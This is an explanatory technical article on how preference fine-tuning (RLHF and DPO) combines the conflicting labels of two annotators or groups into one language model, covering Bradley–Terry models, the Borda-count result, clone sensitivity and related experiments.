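# Combining the conflicting preferences of two annotators when fine-tuning one language model

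## How does feedback from two annotators reach a single language model?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers use people's judgements of the model's answers to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. The earlier, much larger stage only teaches the model to continue text, and that text contains both good and bad answers. People find it hard to write down what makes an answer good, but they can usually pick the better of two. Developers therefore ask annotators, who are often paid contractors, which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. The resulting labels are called pairwise feedback.

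This training produces one model, however many people supplied the labels. If two annotators want different things from an answer, some step between the labels and the finished model resolves the conflict, whether or not anyone chose how. Two annotators are the simplest case, but they can also represent two groups, perhaps a large one and a small one, whose members agree among themselves.

### One pair of answers, from label to model

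Suppose a user asks why bread rises. Developers sample two responses from the reference policy, which is the model before preference fine-tuning. A "policy" is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Response a explains yeast and gas in two sentences. Response b takes six paragraphs and covers the chemistry of gluten. An annotator reads both and picks a, and that choice becomes one label in the dataset.

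The developers then train a reward model, a function r that gives each response a score and whose job is to predict the labels. To get from scores to choices they need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that an annotator prefers a to b as

P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predictions, and the zero point is arbitrary. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero (*Training language models to follow instructions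 with human feedback*, 2022).

Psychologists know the same assumption as the Luce choice rule. In this version the annotator has an implicit preference distribution p over responses, and chooses a over b with probability

p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)).

The two formulas are identical if p(a) is proportional to e^(r(a)). Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) use this in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* to give reward training a second interpretation. If the annotator follows the rule and there are enough comparisons, the fitted scores equal the logarithm of that annotator's preference distribution plus a constant.

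Fitting works by minimising the logistic loss, which for each label is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is close to zero when the chosen response already scores far above the rejected one, and large when the scores are far apart in the wrong order. Imagine that 100 labels on the bread question come back as 60 for a and 40 for b. The loss is then smallest when σ(r(a) − r(b)) equals 0.6, which means a score gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41. (Real datasets seldom contain the same pair 100 times. Many similar pairs do the same work.)

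In the last step the developers tune the policy π to earn a high expected reward, minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy π₀:

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with y drawn from π.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for having it: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The problem has an exact solution:

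π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Developers cannot compute Z for all possible texts, so they approach this solution by reinforcement learning. The whole procedure therefore goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A small β can turn a modest preference in the labels into a much stronger one in the tuned policy. Suppose a and b are the only responses and the reference policy gives them equal chances. With β = 1, the tuned policy produces a 60% of the time, which matches its share of the labels. With β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the policy produces a 98% of the time. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this field, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that a weak penalty can turn small errors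 in the scores into large shifts in what the model writes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, merges the last two steps. They turned the exact solution around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy: r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z, the one nobody can compute, cancels. What remains is a logistic loss that depends on nothing but the policy and the reference policy:

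−log σ(β log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − β log(π(d)/π₀(d))),

where c is the chosen response and d the rejected one. Developers can minimise this directly on the labels, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. With ideal data and a flexible enough model the result is the same policy as before. The assumption about how annotators choose is also the same, so DPO offers no escape from a problem that lies in that assumption.

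### Noise and disagreement

The 60–40 split on the bread question could come from a single annotator who slightly prefers short answers and wavers. The Bradley–Terry model describes exactly this kind of person. But it could also come from two annotators who never waver, one who always wants the short answer and gave 60 of the labels, and one who always wants the long answer and gave 40. Write w for the first annotator's share of the labels. If the two label the same mix of pairs, the chance that a label favours a is

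P(a ≻ b) = w · P₁(a ≻ b) + (1 − w) · P₂(a ≻ b),

with P₁ and P₂ the two annotators' own probabilities. In the example w is 0.6. The reward model ends up with the same score gap of 0.41 in both cases, and the policy with the same lopsided odds. Note that w measures only who did how much of the labelling. It may have nothing to do with whose wishes ought to count for more.

With more than two responses the cases come apart. Dumoulin and colleagues contrast one annotator of mixed taste with two annotators of opposite taste, where chance decides who labels each pair and nobody records which of them it was. Labels of that sort, from both annotators and without names, are pooled labels. To see the difference, add a medium-length answer to the bread question and give the annotators these preference distributions (the numbers are invented for illustration):

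| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Second annotator | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| One person of mixed taste (the average) | 0.455 | 0.09 | 0.455 |

The person of mixed taste likes short and long answers but doesn't much like medium ones. By the Luce rule, this person picks short over medium 83% of the time. The first annotator does so 91% of the time and the second 10%, so if each gives half the labels, the pooled labels favour short over medium only 50% of the time, because the annotators' strong but opposite preferences cancel. The Bradley–Terry model fits the mixed-taste person perfectly, but it can't represent differences between annotators, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists among the ways real data violate the model.

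Published agreement rates don't show whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different things. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Two people with identical taste would agree that often if each independently picked the better answer 84% of the time, and so would two perfectly consistent people who want different things on 27% of the pairs. Standard training assumes the first explanation. As Halpern and colleagues put it, this training treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth.

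### Where a conflict can be settled

Halpern and colleagues describe alignment as a path from judgements to a learned objective to a policy. Developers can step in at each point.

Developers can combine the annotators' preferences in the labels, before fitting any model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had several labelers judge some of the same pairs of summaries, and found that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is a good result if the researchers' judgments are correct and the labelers sometimes make mistakes. But if the labelers simply have different tastes, majority voting discards the minority's preferences. It also can't resolve disagreements between exactly two annotators, because each one is a tie. The developers must then discard the pair, choose a label at random, or bring in a third person.

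Developers can also combine rewards. They record which annotator gave each label, fit one reward model per annotator, and merge the scores, for instance as w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂. Training a single reward model on pooled labels also resolves the conflict at the reward stage, but without an explicit formula. That model gives each response only one score, and minimizing the logistic loss finds the scores that best fit both annotators' labels.

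They can also wait until the policy stage to combine the preferences. They might tune a separate policy for each annotator and choose at random which one answers, or skip scores and optimise a policy directly on the recorded comparisons. DPO fits most naturally here because it produces no separate reward model to average, although anyone can compute an implicit reward from the resulting policy.

Where the feedback is combined affects the result even when each annotator's weight stays the same. For the three bread answers, with w = 1/2, β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each answer the same probability, averaging the two annotators' scores yields a policy that writes the medium answer 32% of the time. Alternating between their separate policies yields it 9% of the time. The annotators would have to say whether the medium answer is a sensible compromise or one that neither of them asked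 for.

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Aggregation*, a chapter in an online Stanford textbook, introduces it with the example of annotators who disagree about a model's responses. The field's least controversial requirement is that the chosen response be Pareto-optimal, meaning that there is no other response that both annotators prefer to it. A long answer full of mistakes fails this test if both would rather have a correct one. The short, medium and long answers in the table all pass, because the annotators disagree about which is better in every pair.

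The problem of combining preferences first arises with two annotators. When they agree, Pareto-optimality determines the choice. When they disagree, a majority vote ties, so the choice has to depend on something else, such as how strongly each person feels, how much weight each carries, or chance.

### What laboratories report

For InstructGPT, an early example, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and, to save money, had most comparisons labeled by just one person each, so the data mostly didn't show where labelers disagreed on a given pair. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of the labelers. These models predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time. The gap is small, but the contractors had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they agreed with the researchers, so they were probably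 more alike than the public. Ouyang and colleagues also warn that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target where labelers disagree, and suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects that group.

Since then, AI feedback and written rules have replaced some human feedback. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, an early post, describes a training phase in which an AI system, instead of a human, uses a list of written principles to pick the more harmless of two outputs. Anthropic has since replaced that list with a much longer document. Its *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude uses this document to produce synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses. The current document, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, states that it is the final authority and that all other guidance and training should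 be consistent with it.

Developers still collect human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists "preference selection" first among its crowd workers' tasks, before safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It gives no figure for the weight of these choices relative to AI feedback, and its description of crowd work includes no rule for conflicting labels. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce such labels to a majority vote and discard the disagreement as noise.

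A written constitution does not remove the disagreement either. Halpern and colleagues point out that people then have to agree on the principles, and someone still has to decide what happens when two principles conflict. On the bread question, "be concise" and "be thorough" would conflict.

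## What does a model learn if it is trained as though there were one annotator?

A single-annotator model is a reward model or policy that developers train on pooled labels as though one person had given them all. Training recovers that person's taste if there really was only one, but with two annotators it ranks each response by how often it wins its comparisons, averaged over both people. A compromise response can come first or last in that ranking, depending on how quickly each annotator's liking falls as responses get further from their favourite, and sometimes on which other responses are in the dataset.

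### With one annotator, training recovers a taste

If an annotator follows the Luce choice rule, reward learning recovers that person's preference distribution p, as Dumoulin and colleagues prove. They assume unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores, and some chance for every pair of responses to appear in the data. The reward that minimises the logistic loss then satisfies

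e^(r(a)) ∝ p(a) for every response a.

On this reading, reward learning is a case of density estimation, the statistical task of estimating a probability distribution from observations.

For any one pair, the expected loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the annotator's real one. Setting r = log p achieves this on every pair at once, so no other reward can have a lower loss. Any reward that does equally well must satisfy r(a) − r(b) = log p(a) − log p(b) for all pairs, so it can differ from log p only by a constant added to every score.

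Dumoulin and colleagues also checked this in a simulation. The responses were numbers between −10 and 10, and a single artificial annotator's preferences had a narrow peak near −2.5 and a broad one near 2.5. A small neural network trained on 32,768 labelled pairs reproduced both peaks. So a reward model can represent a preference for two opposite things, and any failure with two annotators needs another explanation.

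There is reason to doubt that people follow the Luce rule when they compare texts. Any particular long text is very improbable, even under a distribution that produces only long texts, because there are so many of them. The same paper considers an artificial annotator whose preference distribution is a language model trained on long sentences. Under the Luce rule, this annotator picks short sentences over long ones about 97% of the time, although it should prefer long ones. The theorem also holds for a family of other choice rules, including one that corrects for length, as long as the training assumes the rule that the annotator actually follows. The examples here avoid the problem by treating each answer as a single option.

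The tuned policy depends on the reference policy π₀ and the penalty strength β as well as the reward. If the annotator follows the Luce rule, the tuned policy is proportional to π₀(y) · p(y)^(1/β), where p is the annotator's preference distribution. If π₀ is uniform and β = 1, the model produces each answer y with probability p(y).

### Two annotators and a medium answer

Return to the question of why bread rises, with a short, a medium and a long answer. Annotator S likes short answers and annotator L likes long ones. This time their utilities are:

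| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator S | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Annotator L | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Each annotator slightly dislikes the medium answer and strongly dislikes the extreme opposite their own. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these utilities as the scores. Each annotator provides half the labels, and the reference policy is uniform.

When medium is compared with short, S picks medium with probability σ(−1) = 0.269 and L picks it with probability σ(3) = 0.953, so the pooled labels favour medium 61.1% of the time. By symmetry, they also favour medium over long 61.1% of the time. Comparisons between short and long split evenly, because S almost always picks short and L almost always picks long.

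The log odds of 0.611 to 0.389 are 0.45. A reward that scores the medium answer 0.45 higher than both extremes, and scores the extremes equally, reproduces all three percentages exactly. With β = 1, this reward gives the policy (0.280, 0.440, 0.280), so the medium answer becomes the most common.

Now replace the two annotators by one person whose taste is the average of theirs. In terms of preference distributions, S has (0.721, 0.265, 0.013) and L has the mirror image. The average is (0.367, 0.265, 0.367), and by the density-estimation theorem that is also the policy that training produces. The medium answer is now the least common. Lowering β to 0.1 pushes the two cases much further apart:

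| Source of the labels | β | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and L, pooled | 1 | 0.280 | 0.440 | 0.280 |
| One person of averaged taste | 1 | 0.367 | 0.265 | 0.367 |
| S and L, pooled | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.978 | 0.011 |
| One person of averaged taste | 0.1 | 0.490 | 0.019 | 0.490 |

The difference arises because the person of mixed taste likes each answer as much as S and L do on average, whereas pooling the labels averages their choices. The person of mixed taste prefers short to medium and picks it 58% of the time. In the pooled labels, L picks medium over short 95% of the time, because L likes short much less, even though medium isn't L's favourite. S only mildly prefers short to medium and picks short 73% of the time. Medium leads in the pooled labels because each annotator chooses it over the extreme they dislike.

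Statisticians call the pooled version a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. A 2026 review, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, calls such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". One difficulty is that a mixture usually isn't a Bradley–Terry model itself, so no single set of scores reproduces it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test. A single reward can fit the labels exactly if and only if the log odds for the pairs add up to zero around every loop, such as medium over short, short over long, long over medium. This is because differences between scores always cancel around a loop.

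The bread labels pass, with 0.45 + 0 − 0.45 = 0. They are identical to the labels of one person who mildly prefers medium answers, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the data reflect only one taste. This result depends on the two annotators having equal weight, though. If S gives 60% of the labels, the log odds are 0.17 for medium over short and 0.39 for short over long. These add up to 0.56, but the log odds for medium over long are 0.75. No reward can match all three, so the fitted scores compromise between them.

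### When the compromise comes last

The medium answer won because of the two annotators' particular utilities. Suppose that S instead has utilities (4, 1, 0) for short, medium and long answers, and L has (0, 1, 4). Each annotator now strongly prefers one kind of answer and has only a weak preference between the other two. S picks medium over short only 4.7% of the time and L does so 73% of the time, for an average of 38.9%. The medium answer's reward is therefore 0.45 below that of the short and long answers. The policy at β = 1 is (0.379, 0.242, 0.379), and at β = 0.1 the model writes a medium answer about once in 180 tries.

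A general rule covers both cases. Let d₁ be the drop in utility from an annotator's favourite to the medium answer, and d₂ the further drop from medium to the least-liked answer. If the two annotators are mirror images with equal weight, the pooled chance that medium beats either extreme is

½ + ½ · (σ(d₂) − σ(d₁)).

Medium wins if the second drop is larger than the first and loses if it is smaller. In the first example the drops are 1 and 3, and in the second they are 3 and 1. (The preference distributions of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 in the opening section correspond to drops of 2.3 and 2.2, which is why those pooled labels came out almost even.)

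Published warnings that standard training promotes mediocrity don't necessarily apply to two annotators with opposite tastes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which medium-length summaries rank first although nobody strongly favours them. The example has three equally common types of annotator. Two have utilities of (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 4) for short, medium and long summaries, and the third slightly prefers medium. With all three types, medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either extreme. Without the third type, it would rank last.

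### The ranking is a Borda count

These examples were symmetric enough to solve by hand. For labels of any kind, a theorem gives the order of the learned scores, though not their size. Write D for the distribution from which developers draw the responses they compare, and P(y ≻ z) for the share of pooled labels that favour y over z. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of winning:

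B(y) = E[P(y ≻ z)], with z drawn from D,

where a comparison of y with itself counts as a tie. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, an 18th-century advocate of a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and every candidate earns a point for each rival ranked lower. The theorem states that the learned reward puts responses in the order of their Borda counts.

It needs two idealisations. The supply of labels is unlimited, so that the shares P are exact, and the reward model can give every response its own score without affecting any other. With y and z drawn independently from D, the loss is then

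L(r) = −E[P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))].

Differentiate with respect to the score of one response y. Each comparison of y with some z contributes the predicted chance that y wins minus the actual chance, so

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)], with z drawn from D.

At the minimum this is zero for every y in the dataset, which means that

B(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The reward model may get individual pairs wrong, but its errors on the pairs that involve y cancel out. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher Borda count than another if and only if it has a higher score, which completes the proof.

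Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Several later authors, including Bradley and Terry, rediscovered it, but they all assumed that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model, which the proof does not require. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF with "hidden context", which is anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. Their main example is the annotator's identity. Shirali and colleagues proved that the same holds for DPO, where the ratio of the tuned policy to the reference policy follows the Borda order, so skipping the reward model does not change the result.

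If self-comparisons are left out, medium has a Borda count of 0.611 in the first bread example, and short and long have 0.445 each. The theorem also covers groups of unequal size. Suppose S is a group that gives 68% of the labels, and the utilities are the same as in the first example. Short now beats medium in 51% of comparisons and long in 67%. Medium still gets the highest reward because it beats long in 73% of comparisons, and its Borda count is 0.611 against 0.593 for short. The larger group doesn't get its favourite until it supplies a little over 70% of the labels.

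If each response has a free score, training always respects unanimity. When both annotators give a higher utility to a than to b, each is also more likely to pick a than b over any third response, so a has the higher Borda count. But a real reward model scores all responses with one set of parameters, so this guarantee can fail. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, training with the logistic loss or many other losses can produce a reward that ranks b above a even though every annotator prefers a.

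A reward model whose only input is length can misrank two answers even when both annotators agree on them. For example, both annotators might prefer a long, thorough answer to either of two brief ones, and prefer the slightly shorter of the brief ones. The large length gaps dominate the fit, so the model learns that longer is better and ranks the brief pair backwards. Large reward models have far richer features and are unlikely to make errors this blatant, but they still only approximate the ideal that the Borda theorem describes.

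### Annotators who never waver

So far both annotators have made noisy choices. L picked medium over short more reliably than S picked short over medium, and this difference gave the reward model some information about how strongly each of them felt. Siththaranjan and colleagues mostly study a simpler annotator who always picks the response with the higher utility and is undecided only when the two utilities are equal.

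Suppose two annotators, S and L, have opposite rankings and equal weight. S always picks the shorter answer of any pair and L always picks the longer. Every pair then splits 50–50, every Borda count is the same, and the learned reward is the same for every answer. The tuned policy therefore equals the reference policy for any value of β. Although S and L judge firmly and consistently, two annotators with no preference would have produced the same dataset.

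Only the annotators' rankings matter here, not their utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count of a response is the average, over annotators, of the share of responses that each one likes less. An annotator who finds long answers slightly tedious therefore contributes as much as one who can't use them at all. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly needs the information. Training on everybody's labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less, even though mentioning it would do more good overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering instead to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

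The even balance is also fragile. If S gives 60% of the labels, every pair splits 60–40 in favour of the shorter answer. The reward for the medium answer is then about 0.27 below short and 0.27 above long, so medium gains nothing from being both annotators' second choice. At β = 0.1 the tuned model writes the short answer 93% of the time.

### Adding a response that nobody prefers

Go back to equal weights and add one response to the dataset, a paraphrase of the short answer that both annotators find slightly worse than the original. S now ranks the four responses short, paraphrase, medium, long. L ranks them long, medium, short, paraphrase. Counting one point for each response ranked lower gives:

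| | Short | Paraphrase | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator S | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Annotator L | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Adding a slightly worse paraphrase of the short answer makes the short answer win, even though neither annotator has changed their mind and the short answer still splits evenly with the medium and long ones. It moves ahead because it beats its own paraphrase every time. With a uniform reference policy over the four responses and β = 0.1, the tuned model writes the short answer 99% of the time, whereas all three answers were equally likely before the paraphrase was added. Adding a slightly worse paraphrase of the long answer instead would have favored the long answer just as strongly.

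Social choice theorists call near-identical candidates clones, and have long known that the Borda count is sensitive to them. The problem is more pressing with language models, because sampling from one tends to produce many versions of the same answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines a training method as robust if adding a near-duplicate answer barely changes any score, and proves that standard reward learning is not robust.

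The researchers also ran a test with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The researchers trained one reward model on the original dataset and another on a version with extra near-duplicates. Descriptions about romance got the highest average reward from the first model, while descriptions about art got the highest from the second. This shows that near-duplicates can change which descriptions score highest even when a neural network is scoring real text. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers built the dataset to produce the effect, and they note that ordinary answers to the prompt may be more balanced.

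To correct for near-duplicates, Halpern and colleagues weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Two near-duplicates then share roughly the weight that one would have had alone. In the Paris test, the weighted method gave nearly the same average rewards with and without duplicates. They note that the weights depend on the measure of distance between texts, which someone still has to choose.

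The guarantee also assumes that annotators' utilities change smoothly with the text and that their choices are noisy, so they split close to 50–50 on two nearly identical answers. S and L violate this because they always reject the worse of two paraphrases. If the short answer and its paraphrase share a third of the total weight, the short answer still wins, with a weighted Borda count of 0.58 against 0.50 for medium and long. Real annotators are less reliable on such close pairs, so the effect should be weaker for them.

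### Which pairs get compared

Clones are a special case of a broader dependence. The Borda count averages over D, so a response's rank can depend on how often developers sampled its rivals. Shirali and colleagues have a striking example with two noisy annotator types of equal weight:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

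Responses 1 and 2 appear equally often in the data, and response 3 is rare. Training ranks response 2 above response 1 if response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks response 1 higher if response 3 makes up 4%. Response 2 wins 50.2% of its comparisons with response 1, but response 1 does better against response 3, winning 57% of the time compared with 52% for response 2. Once response 3 makes up more than about 3.7% of the samples, this advantage outweighs the direct comparison. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited labels.

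Noise in the annotators' choices can affect the ranking as much as the sampling does. If developers sample all three responses equally often, response 1 ranks above response 2. But if both types of annotator are less consistent, so that every utility difference has half the effect on their choices, response 2 ranks above response 1 again.

In this example, the problem arises only because of the third response. If two Bradley–Terry annotators have equal weight, the response with the higher average utility is always more likely to win a direct comparison, because σ(x) + σ(y) is greater than 1 exactly when x + y is positive, where x and y are the two annotators' utility differences. This is not always true with unequal weights or more than two annotators.

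How often developers sample each pair affects the fitted reward only when the labels fail the loop test, because the fitted scores then have to trade errors on one pair against errors on another. In the first bread example, one reward fits all three pairs exactly, so it remains the best fit however often developers sample each pair. Mixtures usually fail the test, so developers should expect the reward to depend somewhat on sampling.

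Shirali and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, and computed the ranking that pooled comparisons would give. The Borda count put the third of the four answers first, although each group ranked it second or third. Average utility put "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in how often each answer came up for comparison was enough to change the Borda winner. The comparisons are hypothetical, because the respondents never compared pairs of answers.

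In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss from training as though there were one annotator by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility of the trained policy. For RLHF and DPO with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, this ratio can be unbounded in the worst case, depending on how developers sample the comparison pairs. This result describes the least favourable population and sampling scheme, and typical losses may be far smaller.

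### Is the middle answer a failure?

Dumoulin and colleagues find that a model trained as though there were one annotator can learn a compromise between conflicting preferences. In their simulations, a model trained on the choices of an iced-coffee drinker and a hot-coffee drinker settles on lukewarm coffee, and one trained on tastes for short and long sentences writes many medium ones. They call the problem annotator misspecification, because the training assumes one kind of annotator and the labels come from another. Halpern and colleagues describe the same tendency more neutrally. They say the Borda count rewards broad acceptability and often picks a response that no group strongly objects to, though they also cite the classic complaint that it favours the bland over the distinctive.

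In the first bread example, suppose the alternative to a medium answer is a coin toss between a short one and a long one. If we take the utilities in the table at face value, S gets −1 from the medium answer and an average of −2 from the coin toss, since short is worth 0 and long is worth −4. L gets the same two values. Both therefore prefer the medium answer, and a model that writes it 98% of the time serves them both well.

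But those utilities are logarithms of the preference distribution, up to a constant. If the probabilities themselves measure how much S values each answer, the medium answer is worth 0.265 and the coin toss is worth 0.367, the average of 0.721 and 0.013. On this scale, both S and L prefer the coin toss to the medium answer, which is the one the pooled model has converged on.

The two views in the literature differ mainly in the standard they use to judge pooled training. Shirali and colleagues take the average of the annotators' Bradley–Terry rewards as the proper target. By that standard, pooled training ranks the answers correctly in both symmetric bread examples, putting medium first when the drops are 1 and 3 and last when they are 3 and 1. Dumoulin and colleagues judge the policy by whether it covers the responses that are likely under each annotator's preference distribution, and by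 that standard pooled training fails in the first example.

Pairwise feedback can't show which scale is right. The chance that S picks medium over short depends only on the ratio p(medium)/p(short), which is the same whether S values answers by p, log p or any other increasing function of p. The labels record only choices between two definite answers, so they don't show how S feels about a gamble.

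Even developers who adopt the logarithmic scale can't infer average utilities from pooled labels. If 67% of labels favour one response over another, each annotator may pick it 67% of the time, which makes the average utility gap 0.69. Or one may pick it 97% of the time and the other 37%, which makes the gap 1.41. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for any training method, the learned reward can differ from two annotators' average reward by an arbitrarily large amount, even if there are only two responses and the label shares are exact.

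## Does this happen in trained models?

Trained models show both effects that the theory predicts. When two annotators have similar weight, the model can learn to give answers that neither likes best, and a larger group often has more influence than its share of the labels would suggest. Most of the evidence comes from artificial annotators and small models, and few tests involve people who want opposite things.

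### Lukewarm coffee and medium-length sentences

Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two annotators choosing between coffee temperatures on a scale from −10 to 10. One liked iced coffee and had a narrow preference distribution centred on −2.5. The other liked hot coffee and had a broader distribution centred on 2.5. For each label, the simulation drew two temperatures at random and had one annotator choose between them, without recording which annotator it was. It used the iced-coffee drinker with probability 2/5 and the hot-coffee drinker with probability 3/5. A network trained on these labels as though they all came from one person missed the temperatures that each annotator liked best and favoured lukewarm coffee instead. The same kind of network reproduced both peaks when the labels came from a single annotator.

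The Borda count explains the result. It is 0.75 for the hot-coffee drinker's favourite, 0.69 for the iced-coffee drinker's, and 0.76 for a coffee at 0, halfway between them. It reaches its maximum of 0.78 at about 1.3, so the compromise is closer to the favourite of the annotator who gave more of the labels.

Dumoulin and colleagues ran a test on text with three small language models, all trained on sentences from a standard collection. The model to be tuned was first trained on sentences of up to about 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). The other two models acted as the annotators, one trained only on sentences of 1 to 20 tokens and the other only on sentences of 30 to 50. The first model generated 32,768 pairs of sentences, and a coin toss decided which annotator judged each pair.

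Under the plain Luce rule, even the long-sentence annotator would pick a short sentence over a long one 97% of the time, because the rule is biased towards short texts. Dumoulin and colleagues therefore replaced p(x) with p(x) to the power 1/length, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If every token has probability 0.1, a 15-token sentence and a 40-token sentence then both score 0.1, instead of 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁴⁰. With this correction, the long-sentence annotator picks the short sentence 5% of the time.

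After training on the pooled labels, the model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator does. In a control run, a single annotator judged the pairs, with a preference distribution that was the average of the original two annotators' distributions. The model tuned on those labels wrote both short and long sentences, as it should.

The paper treats the medium sentences as the textual version of lukewarm coffee, but its own figures suggest a different mechanism. They give each annotator's average choices between sentences of up to 20 tokens, 21 to 29 tokens, and 30 or more. The last row of this table is the average of the other two:

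| | Short over medium | Short over long | Medium over long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sentence annotator | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Long-sentence annotator | 25% | 5% | 16% |
| Pooled labels | 60% | 53% | 57% |

Short sentences, not medium ones, win the pooled comparisons by a small margin. The tuned model more likely writes medium sentences because the two annotators' preferences nearly cancel out, leaving it close to the starting model, which had learned from sentences of all lengths. These averages hide differences between individual sentences, so they don't establish which explanation is right. A model that writes middling answers after training on pooled labels may have learned a compromise or very little.

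### A large group and a small one

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied groups of unequal size in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to write film reviews. The group that gave 80% of the labels preferred reviews with a more positive tone, while the group that gave the other 20% preferred shorter ones. After standard reward training and reinforcement learning, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the smaller group wanted.

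The two groups' preferences don't directly conflict, because a review can be both positive and short. The larger group preferred positive reviews regardless of length, and the smaller group preferred short ones regardless of tone. If both groups choose consistently, a review's Borda count is 0.8 times the share of reviews that are less positive plus 0.2 times the share that are longer. An ideal reward model would therefore still give the shorter of two equally positive reviews a higher score. But tone has four times the weight of brevity, so a review that overtakes 11% of the others in tone can fall behind 40% of them in brevity and still gain. If longer reviews tend to sound more positive, the language model can therefore earn a higher reward by writing at length.

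A larger experiment did set up a conflict. GPT-4 played two groups of users, one wanting answers that an elementary school pupil could easily understand, the other wanting answers that only a PhD student in the field could. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on both groups' labels, based on Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and varied the ratio of users. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with each group on test pairs:

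| Larger to smaller group | Larger group | Smaller group | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

When the larger group supplies twice as many labels as the smaller one, accuracy for the smaller group already falls slightly below 50%. All eight group accuracies are multiples of 0.004, so each group probably had about 250 test pairs, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The smaller group's losses are far larger than that, but the larger group's gain of 5 points is less than two standard errors.

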